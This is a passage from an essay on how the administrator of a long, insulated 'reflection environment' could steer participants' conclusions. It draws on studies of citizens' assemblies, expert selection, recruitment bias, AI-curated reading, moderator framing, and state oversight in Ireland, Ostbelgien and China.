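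When an expert spoke almost entirely about one topic, the statistical model predicted that the topic would take up about half of a later question session (95% confidence interval 40% to 70%). Opening addresses and other items on the programme had no such effect. The researchers conclude that experts structure the discussion without dominating it. They also found that topics from the 23 presentations by women carried over into the questions less than topics from the 41 by men. An administrator could therefore invite equal numbers of experts from each side and still give one side less influence.

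The study probably overstates how far experts led members' thinking. The text of the question sessions includes the experts' answers, so some of the overlap is experts returning to their own subjects. Organisers also restricted some sessions to particular topics, which would produce overlap whoever spoke. No recordings exist of the private table discussions. Most importantly, the study measures only which topics came up, and members can spend an hour on an expert's topic and still reject her view. The researchers cite some evidence on whether experts also influence what members decide. A 2020 study by Muradova, Walker and Colli found that an assembly was more likely to recommend proposals that several experts had repeated.

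Newig's *Does Expert Input Unduly Shape Citizens' Assemblies?* reviews 92 empirical studies and finds substantial evidence that experts influence both deliberation and recommendations. He does not think this is bad in itself, since experts are there to inform people. The influence tends to become undue when time is short, the subject is highly technical, or organisers choose experts secretly or from too narrow a range. With more time, competing experts and neutral facilitation, participants reinterpret what experts tell them and reach their own judgements.

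A reflection environment could last for months, giving participants plenty of time, but its experts might be poorly chosen. According to The Loop's *Citizen assemblies must report on expert diversity and inclusion*, there is no detailed, transparent account of how assemblies find and select their experts. In Ostbelgien, members worked from a list that others had already filtered. Extra months would not make up for a filtered list, because participants behind a barrier could not look up who was missing.

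An administrator could deal with part of this by publishing a list of all the qualified experts, saying how many hold each view, and letting each side choose some of the speakers. But someone still has to decide who is qualified, which is much harder on moral questions than in forensic science.

### Who gets in

Most mini-publics choose their members by lot so that organisers cannot pick people who already agree with them. Organisers typically invite a large random sample and draw the final group from those who volunteer, often with quotas for characteristics such as age and sex. A fair draw removes the organisers' discretion at that step, but it doesn't make a small group resemble the population.

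Spada and Peixoto (2025) report in *The Limits of Representativeness in Citizens’ Assemblies* that the median mini-public in an OECD database has 40 participants. If 60% of the population favours a policy, support among 40 randomly chosen people will usually fall between 45% and 75%. About one such group in fourteen would start with a majority against the policy.

Refusal is a worse problem, because a larger sample does not fix it. Among the 343 mini-publics with usable figures, the median acceptance rate was 4%. (Organisers count acceptance differently, so a British assembly on Brexit that invited 5,000 people could report a rate of either 55% or 23%.) Low acceptance matters because people do not refuse at random. In a 2017 study, Vincent Jacquet found that they refuse for reasons such as disliking public meetings, feeling alienated from politics or doubting that the event will have any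 effect.

Suppose a population is evenly split on whether to trust AI with moral questions. If 6% of those who trust it accept an invitation and 2% of the others do, the overall rate is the usual 4%, but three-quarters of the volunteers trust AI. Quotas for age, sex and region will not correct this if both groups are spread evenly across those categories. This bias can arise without anyone intending it, and it would probably favour the administrator, because people who distrust whoever runs a sealed environment are the least likely to enter it.

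Someone also has to choose the quotas. With four characteristics of five categories each, plus sex, a group needs at least 1,250 people to include every combination once, so organisers have to leave most characteristics out. An administrator can therefore choose which imbalances go uncorrected, for instance by setting a quota for age but not for religion. Compulsory service would reduce refusal, but Spada and Peixoto note that even American juries often overrepresent older, white and better-educated people. Forcing anyone into months of isolation would also be hard to justify.

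Exclusion rules can also skew the group. The Irish assembly excluded anyone who had been, was or intended to be an advocate for a group campaigning on its topics, because such groups could make submissions instead. This rule is a sensible protection against infiltration, but if the topic were what people value in life, a broad reading of it could exclude every active churchgoer and animal welfare volunteer.

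### Who stays, and who replaces them

A group's balance of opinion can also shift because more people leave from one side than the other. If a group of 100 starts evenly split, and 10% of one side and 30% of the other drop out, the first side ends up with 45 of the remaining 80 members, or 56%, though nobody has changed their mind. An administrator could cause this by making the sessions slightly unpleasant for one side, and might do so without noticing.

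The Irish assembly had high turnover. The Citizens' Assembly's *Selection of members* page lists 152 people who at some point held one of its 99 places. Organisers replaced 53 people, 20 of whom had agreed to join but never came to a meeting. Most of those who withdrew gave personal reasons such as illness or a change of job, so there is no sign that one side of a debate left faster than the other. The chair also had discretion over replacements, and she stopped making them partway through the meetings on abortion because newcomers would have missed too much material.

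The best-documented recruitment failure at Ireland's Citizens' Assembly occurred when it replaced members. Thirteen replacements joined for the weekend of 13 and 14 January 2018, when the assembly voted on how Ireland should hold referendums. The polling company RED C was supposed to recruit them by knocking on doors in randomly selected areas, without prior contact. The assembly said in a statement that one RED C recruiter had instead found seven of the thirteen by telephone, through friends and family. RTÉ's *Red C suspends Citizens' Assembly recruiter* reported that RED C had apologised and suspended the recruiter.

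The assembly removed the seven and said it could no longer determine the majority view on four of the questions. One proposal had passed with 52% and another with 51%. If 100 people had voted 52 to 48, removing seven votes from the winning side would turn the result into a 45 to 48 defeat. The statement does not suggest that the recruiter wanted to influence any vote, and cutting corners over Christmas is enough to explain what happened. Still, someone who did want to influence a close vote could have used the same method with only a handful of friends.

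The assembly's secretariat discovered the problem through a random check of the recruitment records. The check worked because the rules permitted only one method, which made any departure a clear breach, and because the secretariat had not done the recruiting itself. A reflection environment whose administrator recruits its own participants would lack that independence. The assembly also published RED C's internal audit and stated which results it could not vouch for. But the check came after the vote, and the group could not easily undo the influence of seven improperly chosen members after months of talking with them.

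### When AI chooses what people read

Participants in a long reflection environment would need a large library, and they would probably use AI to search, rank and summarise it. The AI would then control which material they see each time they ask a question, and this control would be far less visible than a list of invited experts.

Ranking alone can change how people feel about the opposing political party. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) reordered the feeds of 1,256 users of X for ten days during the 2024 American presidential campaign. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or antidemocratic attitudes, and the researchers made these posts more or less prominent. Users' feelings towards the opposing party shifted by more than two points on a 100-point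 scale.

Two points is a small change, and feelings about a rival party are not the same as moral views formed through careful thought. Political posts written to provoke anger may also move people more than a library of essays would. But these participants could still read and watch whatever they liked elsewhere. In a reflection environment, the ranking tool might control nearly everything people read, and for much longer than ten days.

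A slight bias in ranking can matter because people read only a little of what is available. Suppose a participant reads the top five articles on a question, drawn by a ranking tool from a library split evenly between supportive and opposing articles. If the tool picks each article regardless of its side, she has a 50% chance of seeing mostly supportive ones. If each pick has a 60% chance of being supportive, her chance rises to about 68%. Participants won't discover the bias by comparing what they read if they all use the same tool.

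The tool gains further power when it summarises evidence, because evidence on a contested question is usually mixed and a one-line summary has to put it on one side or the other. A system that calls borderline evidence "supportive" has the same effect as the loose inquiry described earlier in this section, but nobody has published its error rate. Checking the summary for false statements would not reveal the problem. Telling the system to be neutral may not prevent it either, since the chatbots that Rahman and colleagues told to be neutral still shifted what people emphasised. The company that supplies the system may also control instructions that neither the administrator nor the participants can see.

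One advantage of AI selection over selection by people is that an auditor can repeat it. The environment can log participants' questions, and an auditor can rerun them with the tool instructed first to favour a view and then to oppose it, and compare the reading lists. This shows how much the instructions could change what people read, but not what they conclude. Participants could also have two tools set up by people who disagree, which applies the reasoning about rival attorneys with little extra work. If both tools run on similar models, they may miss the same books, so participants should still be able to browse the full catalogue without AI.

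## How can framing and facilitation decide the answers?

An administrator with no say over the agenda, the speakers or the library can still influence a group through the facilitators who lead its discussions. Framing is the choice of wording, examples and order when presenting a question or its evidence. A facilitator can frame a question at the start, sum up the argument halfway through, and speak last before a vote.

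### Moderators who take sides

Spada and Vreeland (2013), in *Who Moderates the Moderators?*, tested this on 107 Yale students in a politics course who did not know they were in an experiment. The students had to decide by majority vote whether to write three short papers or one short and one long, and whether to take a single exam on the whole course or a midterm and a final that each covered part of it. They discussed each choice for fifteen minutes in 24 groups of four to six, then voted by secret ballot. The results were binding on the whole class.

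A graduate student moderated each group and was randomly assigned to stay neutral or favour one option. Moderators who favoured an option read out three short prepared remarks, at the start, middle and end, and could otherwise influence the group only by nodding or shaking their heads while students talked.

| Moderator | Students | Preferred the long paper before | Voted for it after |
|---|---|---|---|
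| Argued for the long paper | 32 | 4 | 12 |
| Neutral | 41 | 8 | 7 |
| Argued for three short papers | 34 | 4 | 1 |

The long paper got 37.5% of the vote where moderators argued for it and 17% where they were neutral. Its share was about 35 points higher where moderators argued for it than where they argued against it. In the vote on exams, the single exam got 18.5% where moderators argued for it, 6% where they were neutral, and no votes where they argued against it.

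The 20.5-point estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from just above zero to 41. The interval should probably be wider, because the calculation treats students as independent even though those in the same group shared a moderator and influenced one another. The evidence is stronger when Spada and Vreeland control for students' prior preferences. The estimated effect is then 23 points, 3.4 times its standard error, and would remain statistically significant even if students influenced others in their group considerably.

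Some of the students may have changed their minds for good reasons, since the moderators offered arguments along with their opinions. One argument for the long paper was that the professor would let students use the short paper as a draft, which would save them work. The experiment therefore cannot show how much of the shift came from deference to the moderator.

Moderators could well have more influence elsewhere. These students understood the choice and mostly had a clear preference, and the moderators complained that the script paralysed them. At budget meetings in Porto Alegre, Brazil, one of the researchers had watched moderators interrupt, shout, and warn participants that their projects would get no money if they criticised the city government.

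### When a small shift changes the result

The moderators did not change what the class decided. Even where they argued for the long paper, 20 of 32 students voted against it. A small shift in votes can change a majority decision, but only if opinion is already fairly evenly divided.

Suppose 101 people vote independently, and each has a 45% chance of endorsing a view under one facilitator and a 55% chance under another. The view wins a majority about 16% of the time under the first and 84% under the second. A ten-point shift in individual votes therefore produces steering power of nearly 0.7. If each person's chance rose from 20% to 30% instead, the view would almost never win under either facilitator. An administrator who wanted to steer with little risk of discovery would therefore stay neutral on most questions and intervene only in the close ones.

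### Does the choice of leader matter?

São Tomé and Príncipe, an island state off West Africa, held a national forum on its economic priorities in 2004, after a military coup. Humphreys, Masters and Sandbu (2006), in *The Role of Leaders in Democratic Deliberations*, used the forum as a field experiment. At each of 56 sites, organisers randomly selected three or four discussion leaders from a pool of officials and civil society figures and randomly assigned them to groups of about 15 to 20 people. The 148 groups answered set questions, such as whether to spend money on local clinics or hospitals. According to Spada and Vreeland's summary, the leader's identity accounted for over a third of the variation in the groups' answers.

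The groups' answers also tended to match their leaders' preferences, which suggests that leaders pulled groups towards their own views. But the researchers recorded those preferences about a week after the meetings. By then, a group might have persuaded its leader, or a leader might have claimed to agree with the group's decision in order to look effective.

Imai and Yamamoto, in *Causal Inference with Differential Measurement Error*, calculated how much misreporting the finding could withstand. Groups whose leaders said they preferred hospitals chose hospitals about 50 percentage points more often than other groups did. This supports the conclusion that leaders pulled groups their way only if no more than about 14% of leaders' recorded preferences differed from what they had wanted before the meeting. The limit was about 25% for primary versus secondary schools but 0.2% for roads versus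 public transport, so almost any misreporting would undermine the finding on that last question.

This problem affects only the claim about the direction of the leaders' effect, not the finding that they had one. An effect in either direction is a risk in a reflection environment. An administrator who kept records of the conclusions each facilitator's groups tended to reach could assign facilitators accordingly, without knowing why the groups differed or what the facilitators believed.

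A study in Tanzania found no such influence. For *Deliberative Democracy and the Resource Curse*, Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues (2020) invited a national sample of voters to spend two days discussing how to manage revenue from natural gas. They randomly assigned participants and facilitators to groups of about fifteen, and told the facilitators to encourage people to speak but give no opinions of their own. Each participant answered a confidential questionnaire before and after the discussions, and the groups did not vote or seek consensus.

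Changes in participants' opinions were not associated with their facilitators' initial views. Because those views came first, the timing problem in São Tomé does not arise. Facilitators also reported their groups' opinions, and Sandefur and colleagues found no tendency for them to skew these reports towards their own preferences. James Fishkin, one of the researchers, holds the trademark on Deliberative Polling, the format the study tested, so independent confirmation would be useful.

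The Tanzanian format differed from the one in São Tomé in at least two relevant ways: its facilitators were passive, and its participants answered privately. The study cannot show which of these caused the result. Both are easy to copy, but a reflection environment might last for months, and facilitators would probably find it harder to hide their opinions from people they saw every week.

### Framing and moral judgment

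Framing also affects moral judgments, which are closer to people's basic values than opinions about course requirements or public spending. For *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman asked professional philosophers, other academics and people outside universities to judge a series of imaginary cases. In the best known, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone switches it to a track where it will kill one person or, in another version, pushes one person into its path. People who read the pushing version first tend to judge switching more harshly than people who read the switching version first.

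The order of the cases influenced philosophers about as much as it influenced the other two groups. It also affected which general principles they accepted afterwards, such as that harming someone as a means is worse than harming them as a side effect. This is especially worrying for a reflection environment because general principles are much of what it is meant to produce. A facilitator who wanted participants to reject a principle could start with the example that makes it look worst.

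In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman tried to reduce the effects of order and wording. They made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to consider other versions of the case and other ways of describing it. They also described a choice between public health programmes to some participants in terms of lives saved and to others in terms of deaths. The delay did not reduce either effect. Philosophers who said they knew these problems well, or already had a stable opinion about them, were no less affected than others.

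Later work is slightly more favorable to the experts. In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2022), Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann tested ethicists and laypeople for five well-known biases. Some of the biases affected the ethicists too, though the ethicists sometimes did a little better than the laypeople. An administrator therefore could not rule out framing effects by filling an environment with philosophers.

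These experiments used short questionnaires about unusual cases, and participants didn't spend weeks arguing with people who had seen the cases in a different order. Such arguments might well weaken the effects. But if the administrator gives everyone in the environment the same introductory course, they will all have seen the cases in the same order.

### AI as facilitator

The Habermas Machine, a system from Google DeepMind, takes over one of a facilitator's main tasks, which is to put a group's shared view into words. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues describe it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). It works as follows:

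1. Each participant privately writes an opinion on a question.
2. A language model uses these opinions to draft many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each participant would rank the drafts, and the system uses the predictions to hold a simulated election.
4. Participants read the winning statement and write criticisms of it.
5. The system drafts new statements in light of the criticisms and holds another simulated election.

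The trials had 5,734 participants. They preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and rated the machine's as clearer, more informative and less biased. Participants often changed their own views, and groups moved closer together. The researchers found that successful statements included dissenting opinions while respecting the majority. They replicated the main findings in an online citizens' assembly with a representative British sample.

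People's preference for the machine's statements is weak evidence about whether an administrator could use the machine to steer them. Suppose five people are discussing what we owe to animals. All five might accept the statement "The law should prevent animal suffering where the cost is reasonable," and might equally accept "People should make their own choices about food, with better information about animal suffering." These statements support quite different policies, and an administrator could determine which one the group sees by giving the drafting model a hidden instruction. Participants would have a fair chance to criticise the draft and might rate the result highly, without knowing that they would have liked the other statement just as much.

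The simulated election limits this kind of steering, since a statement that participants would dislike should lose to a better one. But the election can only select from the drafts it receives, so the administrator can influence which of several about equally popular statements wins by controlling which drafts are entered. On moral questions, there could be many such statements. Showing participants the three most popular drafts that differ in substance, or letting them enter their own, would be a partial safeguard.

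A system that looks for common ground also favours agreement. In *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025), Manon Revel and Théophile Pénigaud think such tools can help find where people might agree, but warn against using them to make binding decisions or to justify decisions after the fact. In a reflection environment, a statement that everyone can sign may hide the disagreement that participants ought to explore.

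Human facilitators may share this bias. Spada and Vreeland note that laboratory groups without moderators tend to become more extreme, while moderated Deliberative Polls do not. They suggest that professional moderators, who are often trained in conflict resolution, may be nudging people towards consensus. If so, comparing an AI facilitator with a human one would not reveal a bias that both have.

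The same limitation affects a large Finnish trial of automated moderation. In *Good deliberation regardless of mode?*, Lindell, Fishkin and colleagues randomly assigned 671 people to discuss drug policy and fuel prices face to face with a human moderator, by video call with a human moderator, or on an online platform with an automated one. In their conference abstract, they predict that opinions and knowledge will change equally in all three conditions, but they report no results. Even if they are right, the trial will show only that the automated moderator can reasonably replace a human under normal conditions. To find out how far an administrator could use it to steer people, researchers would need to instruct some automated moderators to favour one side and some the other, as the Yale researchers did with human moderators.

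### Is all framing capture?

A critic of these findings could object that if influence through framing counts as capture, then every discussion is captured, because someone has to choose the wording of the question and the first example. The term would then be useless for distinguishing one discussion from another.

The critic is right that influence alone does not amount to capture. In some of the Yale groups, nobody could speak twice until everyone had had a chance to speak. On the choice of papers, this rule raised the vote for the long paper, the less popular option, by about 17 points, whichever way the moderator leaned. It had no detectable effect on the choice of exams. The rule was not capture, because nobody chose it to help the long paper and it is a fair way to run a discussion.

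But suppose an administrator learned that the rule helps minorities, then imposed the rule only when the administrator agreed with the minority. Each discussion would follow a fair rule, but the administrator would still be steering. The definition of steering power handles both cases, because its test is whether the result depends on the administrator's preference. An administrator can reduce that dependence by choosing its speaking rules and order of examples before it knows which conclusion they will help, and keeping them for every topic.

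It also matters whether a frame gives the group something new to consider. Saying that a programme will save 200 of 600 people gives the same information as saying that 400 of them will die. A group that approves the programme under one description and rejects it under the other has not learned a reason to change its mind. But a facilitator who asks how a policy would affect people not yet born may raise something the group had overlooked, and the group could then reasonably change its answer.

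Many frames fall in between. The questions "What do we owe future generations?" and "How much should people give up today?" draw attention to different relevant considerations. If a group still gives conflicting answers to them after plenty of discussion, it may have no single view for the administrator to discover. The critic's point is strongest here, but it counts against reporting either answer alone, because an administrator who presents one as the group's considered view has made the decision for the group.

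### Reducing the effects of framing

The simplest remedy is to rotate frames, randomly assigning participants different wordings or orders. Suppose 62% of participants given one frame endorse a principle, compared with 44% of those given another. The average is 53%, a narrow majority. If the administrator had included a third frame, under which 38% endorse the principle, the average would have been 48%, short of a majority. Rotation therefore leaves some power with whoever chooses the set of frames, so the administrator should publish the result for each frame instead of only an average.

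Detecting a framing effect through rotation also takes many participants. By the usual formula, an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 62% and 44% requires nearly 120 participants per frame. The median mini-public has 40 members, or 20 per frame if it uses two frames. A small environment could still rotate its frames, but the lack of a clear difference would not show that framing had no effect.

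A second option is to let opponents write rival frames, since they have a reason to notice a slanted one. Spada and Vreeland cite evidence that opposing frames can cancel each other out. They also suggest having moderators with different views work together, and assigning moderators at random. The two sides of an existing controversy are easy to identify, but participants in a reflection environment who are still working out what they value may not have divided into sides yet, and the best frame might be one that neither side would think of. Opponents can also share an assumption, which then appears in both frames.

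Third, the administrator could tell participants how it framed the question and ask whether they still endorse their answer. This respects their judgment and takes little effort. But the philosophers Schwitzgebel and Cushman studied remained vulnerable to framing even when they knew about framing effects and had time to consider other descriptions, so a "yes" would be weak evidence that the framing hadn't swayed them. People may also defend a conclusion simply because they have already argued for it. A warning at the start might do more, since Spada and Vreeland cite studies in which people resisted persuasion better when they knew a speaker meant to persuade them.

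A better test would combine these ideas. People who disagree would write the frames, and the administrator would randomly assign each frame to a separate group. After a provisional vote, the groups would exchange frames, read each other's reasons, and vote again in private. Support might start at 62% in one group and 44% in the other. If it ended at 54% and 52%, discussion would have removed most of the difference, and the administrator could report a nearly even split. If it ended at 61% and 45%, the answer would still depend on which frame people saw first, and the administrator should report that participants had not reached a stable view.

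Nobody seems to have tried this over weeks or months, and it would roughly double the time each question takes. It would make most sense for questions where opinion is closely divided, since a facilitator could most easily change the result there.

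## What happens when a state is the administrator?

A state is the obvious candidate for administrator because somebody has to enforce the insulation. Participants can promise not to look at outside material, but they cannot stop a company from aiming persuasive AI at them or their families. A legislature can make that a crime, give the police power to investigate it, and require employers to keep participants' jobs open. It can also fund the environment from taxes, so the administrator does not have to please a donor or sell anything.

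Citizens can also hold a state to account. Participants who think officials have broken the rules can go to court, and voters who dislike how a government runs the environment can vote it out. In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue more broadly that regular elections, separated powers and individual rights make it hard for any one institution to set a society's values permanently.

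The first argument against having a state as administrator is that it has a stake in what participants conclude. A government needs its citizens to pay taxes, obey the law and perhaps fight, and the party in power needs their votes. If participants spent a year considering how much obedience people owe the state, the state would be overseeing an inquiry into its own authority. Even questions that sound remote from politics affect the state, since what we owe to animals matters to farm policy and what we owe to future generations matters to public debt.

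Elections are also a blunt way to control an administrator. Each voter has one vote to cast on a government's whole record, and few would base it on how ministers treated a few hundred participants. Elections can even endanger a well-run environment. Suppose the environment is meant to last fifty years, with an election every five, and each election has a 10% chance of producing a government that will close it or use it for its own ends. The environment's chance of getting through all ten elections is 0.9 to the power of 10, or about 35%.

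### Juries in state custody

States already insulate some people from outside influence. When a court sequesters a jury, officers keep the jurors together and away from other people until the trial ends. The jurors depend on state officials for nearly everything while they form a judgment, as participants in a sealed environment might, though jurors are not rethinking their values and most go home within days or weeks.

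The U.S. Supreme Court's *Turner v. Louisiana* (1965) concerned the trial of a man named Turner for a murder committed during a robbery. The judge put the jury in the sheriff's charge. For three days, deputies drove the jurors to meals and to their lodgings, ate and talked with them, and ran their errands. The judge told the jurors to ask the deputies for anything they needed and to have them make any phone calls. Two of these deputies were the main prosecution witnesses. One of them, who supervised the jury's care, had testified that he persuaded Turner to confess in writing.

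Turner's lawyer asked for a mistrial. The judge refused because nobody had shown that either deputy had discussed the case with a juror. The jury convicted Turner, and he was sentenced to death. Louisiana's highest court disapproved of the arrangement but upheld the conviction because there was no proof of harm.

The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision. It held that such close contact between jurors and key witnesses denied Turner an impartial jury even if the deputies never mentioned the case. The verdict depended on whether the jurors believed these two men, and the jurors were bound to gain confidence in the people looking after them. Justice Clark dissented. He said that if he were a Louisiana judge he would have voted to stop the practice, but he would not call it unconstitutional without evidence of harm, especially since the highest courts of several other states allowed it.

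In *Parker v. Gladden* (1966), a bailiff who looked after an Oregon jury for eight days told one juror that the "wicked fellow" was guilty. He told another that the Supreme Court would correct anything wrong with a guilty verdict. The second remark makes a guilty vote feel less serious, even though it offers no opinion on the evidence. Ten jurors testified that they had heard neither remark, and Oregon allowed conviction by ten votes out of twelve. The U.S. Supreme Court still overturned the conviction, partly because an officer's words carry great weight with jurors he has looked after for that long. It also held that ten impartial jurors were not enough because Parker was entitled to twelve.

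Justice Harlan, dissenting, wanted substantial proof that the remarks had affected the verdict, but the available proof was poor. One juror first denied that the bailiff had influenced her, then testified that he must have done so without her realising it. She was also very upset by the verdict and wanted it overturned. Her testimony illustrates that people often cannot tell what changed their minds, which is why a rule about the arrangement works better than a search for its effects.

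The rule in *Turner*, applied to a reflection environment, would stop anyone with a stake in the conclusion from looking after the participants. A state would struggle to follow it whenever the question concerned its own powers, because every official would have some stake in the answer.

The remedy would also work less well. When a court overturns a verdict, the state can hold another trial with new jurors, who start without knowing what the first jury heard. A court could likewise throw out an environment's conclusions and order a new group to begin, but it could not restore the first group's values to what they were before an official spent months influencing them.

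Someone must also discover the misconduct. According to Harlan, Parker knew of no misconduct when he recorded a tape of questions for jurors from prison, and he described himself as "shooting in the dark." His wife obtained the jury list, found the jurors who had been most sympathetic, and invited three people, including one alternate juror, to her home to hear the tape. The Supreme Court ruled more than five years after the conviction. Parker's life sentence gave him a reason to search, but a participant whose values had quietly shifted might feel no grievance. These two cases reached the Supreme Court because something had gone wrong, so they do not show how often officers misuse custody.

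### Who appoints the organisers in Ireland?

A government can influence an environment by choosing the people who run it, without dealing directly with participants. Ireland has held five citizens' assemblies since its Constitutional Convention over a decade ago, and together these bodies have covered 18 topics. Saintraint (2026), in *Gatekeepers or Guardians?*, explains that a Chair and a Secretary lead each assembly and share decisions about how it works, including when to consult its members. The Prime Minister, whose government commissions the assembly, appoints both.

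This arrangement fits poorly with guidance from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. As Saintraint quotes it, an "arm's-length co-ordinating team" should run the process, separate from the public authority that commissioned it. Such a team would have less reason to protect the government's plans, though it would still have its own views.

Saintraint and her supervisor, Jane Suiter, put this concern to civil servants who had worked on the assemblies. The civil servants replied that the public already trusts them to run core institutions, so trusting them with an assembly should not be controversial. Hiring outsiders would be difficult because Ireland has no deliberation specialists of its own and bringing in British contractors is politically sensitive. Paying private firms could also leave the state without the skills to run assemblies later.

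The civil servants' reply is more convincing for tasks whose results others can check, such as counting votes, where a recount can expose an error. It is less convincing for choosing speakers on a moral question, because nobody has a correct list to compare with a slightly lopsided one. Some critics worry that Chairs in Ireland may shape the outcome in this way, through the selection of experts.

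Still, Saintraint does not report that any Prime Minister used an appointment to get a particular conclusion. Direct appointment may make politicians more willing to take an assembly seriously, though it may also keep out more radical ideas. Chairs and Secretaries have also shown some independence from the government by negotiating for changes such as payment for members, and by adding an advisory group of people with personal experience of the topic.

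One of these improvements may make rule-breaking harder to catch. Civil servants took over the random selection of members, which earlier assemblies had left to outside companies. Saintraint considers the new method more robust, but it removes the separation that allowed the secretariat to catch a recruiter breaking the rules in 2018, so someone else would now need to audit the selection.

The government's greatest power is deciding whether an assembly happens. Abortion got onto the agenda because an independent member of parliament made it a condition of supporting a minority government. No law allows anyone to trigger an assembly without the ruling parties, and the current government has chosen not to hold one. A law might protect assemblies from such decisions, but Saintraint thinks the lack of fixed rules may also have given organisers the freedom to improve the assemblies.

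### Dividing the job in Ostbelgien

The parliament of Ostbelgien, in Belgium, set up a permanent citizens' dialogue with three bodies in 2019 and tried to limit its own influence by dividing the administrator's job.

| Body | Who belongs to it | What it is supposed to do |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens' Assembly | 25 to 50 citizens drawn by lot for each topic | Deliberate and make recommendations, by consensus or a four-fifths vote |
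| Citizens' Council | 24 former assembly members drawn by lot | Set the questions, appoint experts and facilitators, monitor the secretariat and follow up recommendations |
| Permanent Secretariat | A small team of parliamentary civil servants | Handle money, logistics and administration |

Belgium's constitution prevents the recommendations from being binding, but parliament must discuss them with the people who made them and give public reasons for any it rejects. The design therefore gives ordinary citizens most of the powers that an Irish Chair and Secretary hold.

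In a 2025 study, Nino Junius examined how far this system could resist capture by wealthy or powerful outsiders. Junius interviewed 17 people in spring 2023: two of the designers, four members of the Council, ten members of the Assembly and one parliamentary official. The designers had given the Council control over the agenda because they feared manipulation at that stage. Most of the other interviewees had hardly thought about capture before.

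The secretariat had far more power than the designers intended. Council members said that they often followed its lead on the agenda, because its staff had organised several assemblies and they felt overwhelmed. The secretariat also drew up a filtered list of experts, which the Council had always adopted. One member said it would be very hard to tell if the secretariat manipulated the selection. The Council had also asked the secretariat to follow up on the recommendations, because Council members lacked the time and energy.

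The secretariat does not seem to have seized this power. Council members liked how it treated them and were glad of the help. They met once a month for only a small payment, whereas the civil servants do this work as their job. Each member serves 18 months, and a third of the Council changes every six months, so at any given time a typical member has attended about nine meetings. The official told Junius that it was sometimes uncomfortable to realise how much subtle power the civil servants had, and that it was reassuring to answer to parliament as well as to the Council.

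Members of the Assembly also got tired. They were supposed to present their recommendations to parliament, but many did not want to give up another day. The Assembly had been drawn by lot, but those who went were mostly older, highly educated men, so politicians heard its conclusions from an unrepresentative group. The recommendations were numerous and sometimes unclear, so administrators then had to make political choices of their own when carrying them out.

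The system did correct one problem. The Assembly used a single facilitator, a private consultant, and both members and academic observers complained that he steered the discussion too much. He was replaced after a meeting where everyone involved could give their side. Junius takes this as evidence that separate bodies can keep one another in check. But outside academics helped draw attention to the problem, and a reflection environment might not admit them. The people interviewed saw the episode as a poor match between the facilitator and the group, not as capture, and nothing suggests that anyone had paid or pressured him.

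Publicity provided less protection than one might expect. Journalists reported on the new model when it began but paid little attention to what the assemblies later discussed or recommended. One participant said that few acquaintances had heard of it. If hardly anyone reads parliament's reasons for rejecting a recommendation, having to publish them puts little pressure on politicians. Insulating participants from outside information need not make this worse, because their discussions can still be made public, but outsiders would still have to take an interest in them.

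The study measures perceived threats and does not show that capture occurred. None of the 17 people interviewed reported deliberate manipulation, but they were a convenience sample, and only one came from the parliamentary administration. The Council approved every expert list, which could mean that it deferred to the secretariat or, equally, that the lists were good. Someone would have to compare the experts on the filtered lists with those left off to find out which.

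The interviews show how an administrator can gain steering power without asking for it. Part-time citizens hand work to full-time staff, who then make the decisions that come with it. That could happen faster in a reflection environment if its participants could not ask outsiders for help. But participants who lived there for months would have more time for oversight than a Council that meets once a month.

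### Deliberation in an authoritarian state

Ostbelgien and Ireland both have competitive elections and independent courts. *Authoritarian Deliberation* (He and Warren, 2011) examines what can happen without them, using China as its main example. It defines authoritarian deliberation as concentrated power combined with influence by persuasion. Rulers let people exchange reasons and may use their conclusions as guidance, but keep the power to decide.

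A well-known case began in 2005 in Zeguo, a township in the city of Wenling, where a nearly random sample of residents took part in a Deliberative Poll on the local budget. *Authoritarian Deliberation in China* (He and Warren 2017) reports that the process had real power over spending and was so popular that it became permanent. It also cites studies that found the discussion to be of high quality. Baogang He co-wrote some of the research on Chinese Deliberative Polls, so he is not a detached observer, but the claim is plausible because a local government can gain a lot from learning which public works people want.

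The participants could help decide how to spend a local budget, but they had no say over who governed. According to He and Warren, political elites choose the subject and place of such deliberations and try to stop them from spreading to unapproved topics. The discussions are usually local and favour municipal services and economic performance. The Communist Party's instructions on what it calls consultative democracy openly list legitimacy for its leadership among the benefits.

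The limits have moved. When He proposed in 2005 that a public forum should deal with citizens' petitions against officials, a workshop in Beijing dismissed the idea as too idealistic. About a decade later, several local governments were using citizens' juries to examine petitions, and public forums were debating land seizures, demolitions and compensation. In the city of Haining, petitioners can choose their jurors from a pool of a hundred, and the jurors may vote on whether a government body has done its job adequately. A 2014 rule there requires organisers to release the result on the spot, which leaves officials little chance to alter it.

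Other states could usefully copy Haining's rules, but whoever fills the pool still controls who can take part. The pool includes 20 locally elected deputies, nine lawyers and nine mediators as well as 40 ordinary citizens. During the same years as these reforms, the central government increased pressure on dissidents, universities and public spaces. Baogang He and Mark Warren think deliberation could eventually lead to more democracy, but that for now it is more likely to help stabilise authoritarian rule.

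The Chinese cases also show a weakness in measuring steering power one question at a time. A government might allow people to discuss only questions on which it can accept any answer, such as whether to build a road or a sewage plant first. It would then have no need to influence the discussion, and its steering power on each permitted question could be zero. A visitor might watch every session and find nothing wrong. Because the government exercises its control by excluding questions, an assessment of a state administrator has to include a list of the topics it refused.

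Democratic governments restrict topics too. Parliament did not ask Climate Assembly UK whether the country should have a net zero target. But in an open society, people who think a government has left out the important question can take it to a newspaper, a rival party or a protest. Insulation would cut participants off from most of these. Unless participants had their own right to add questions, a reflection environment in a democracy could therefore come to resemble the Chinese forums more than the politics outside it.

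### How much power would a long pause require?

All of these examples involve small groups, while the rest of society carries on as usual. The long reflection would cover everyone, and a state or group of states would need far more power to protect it.

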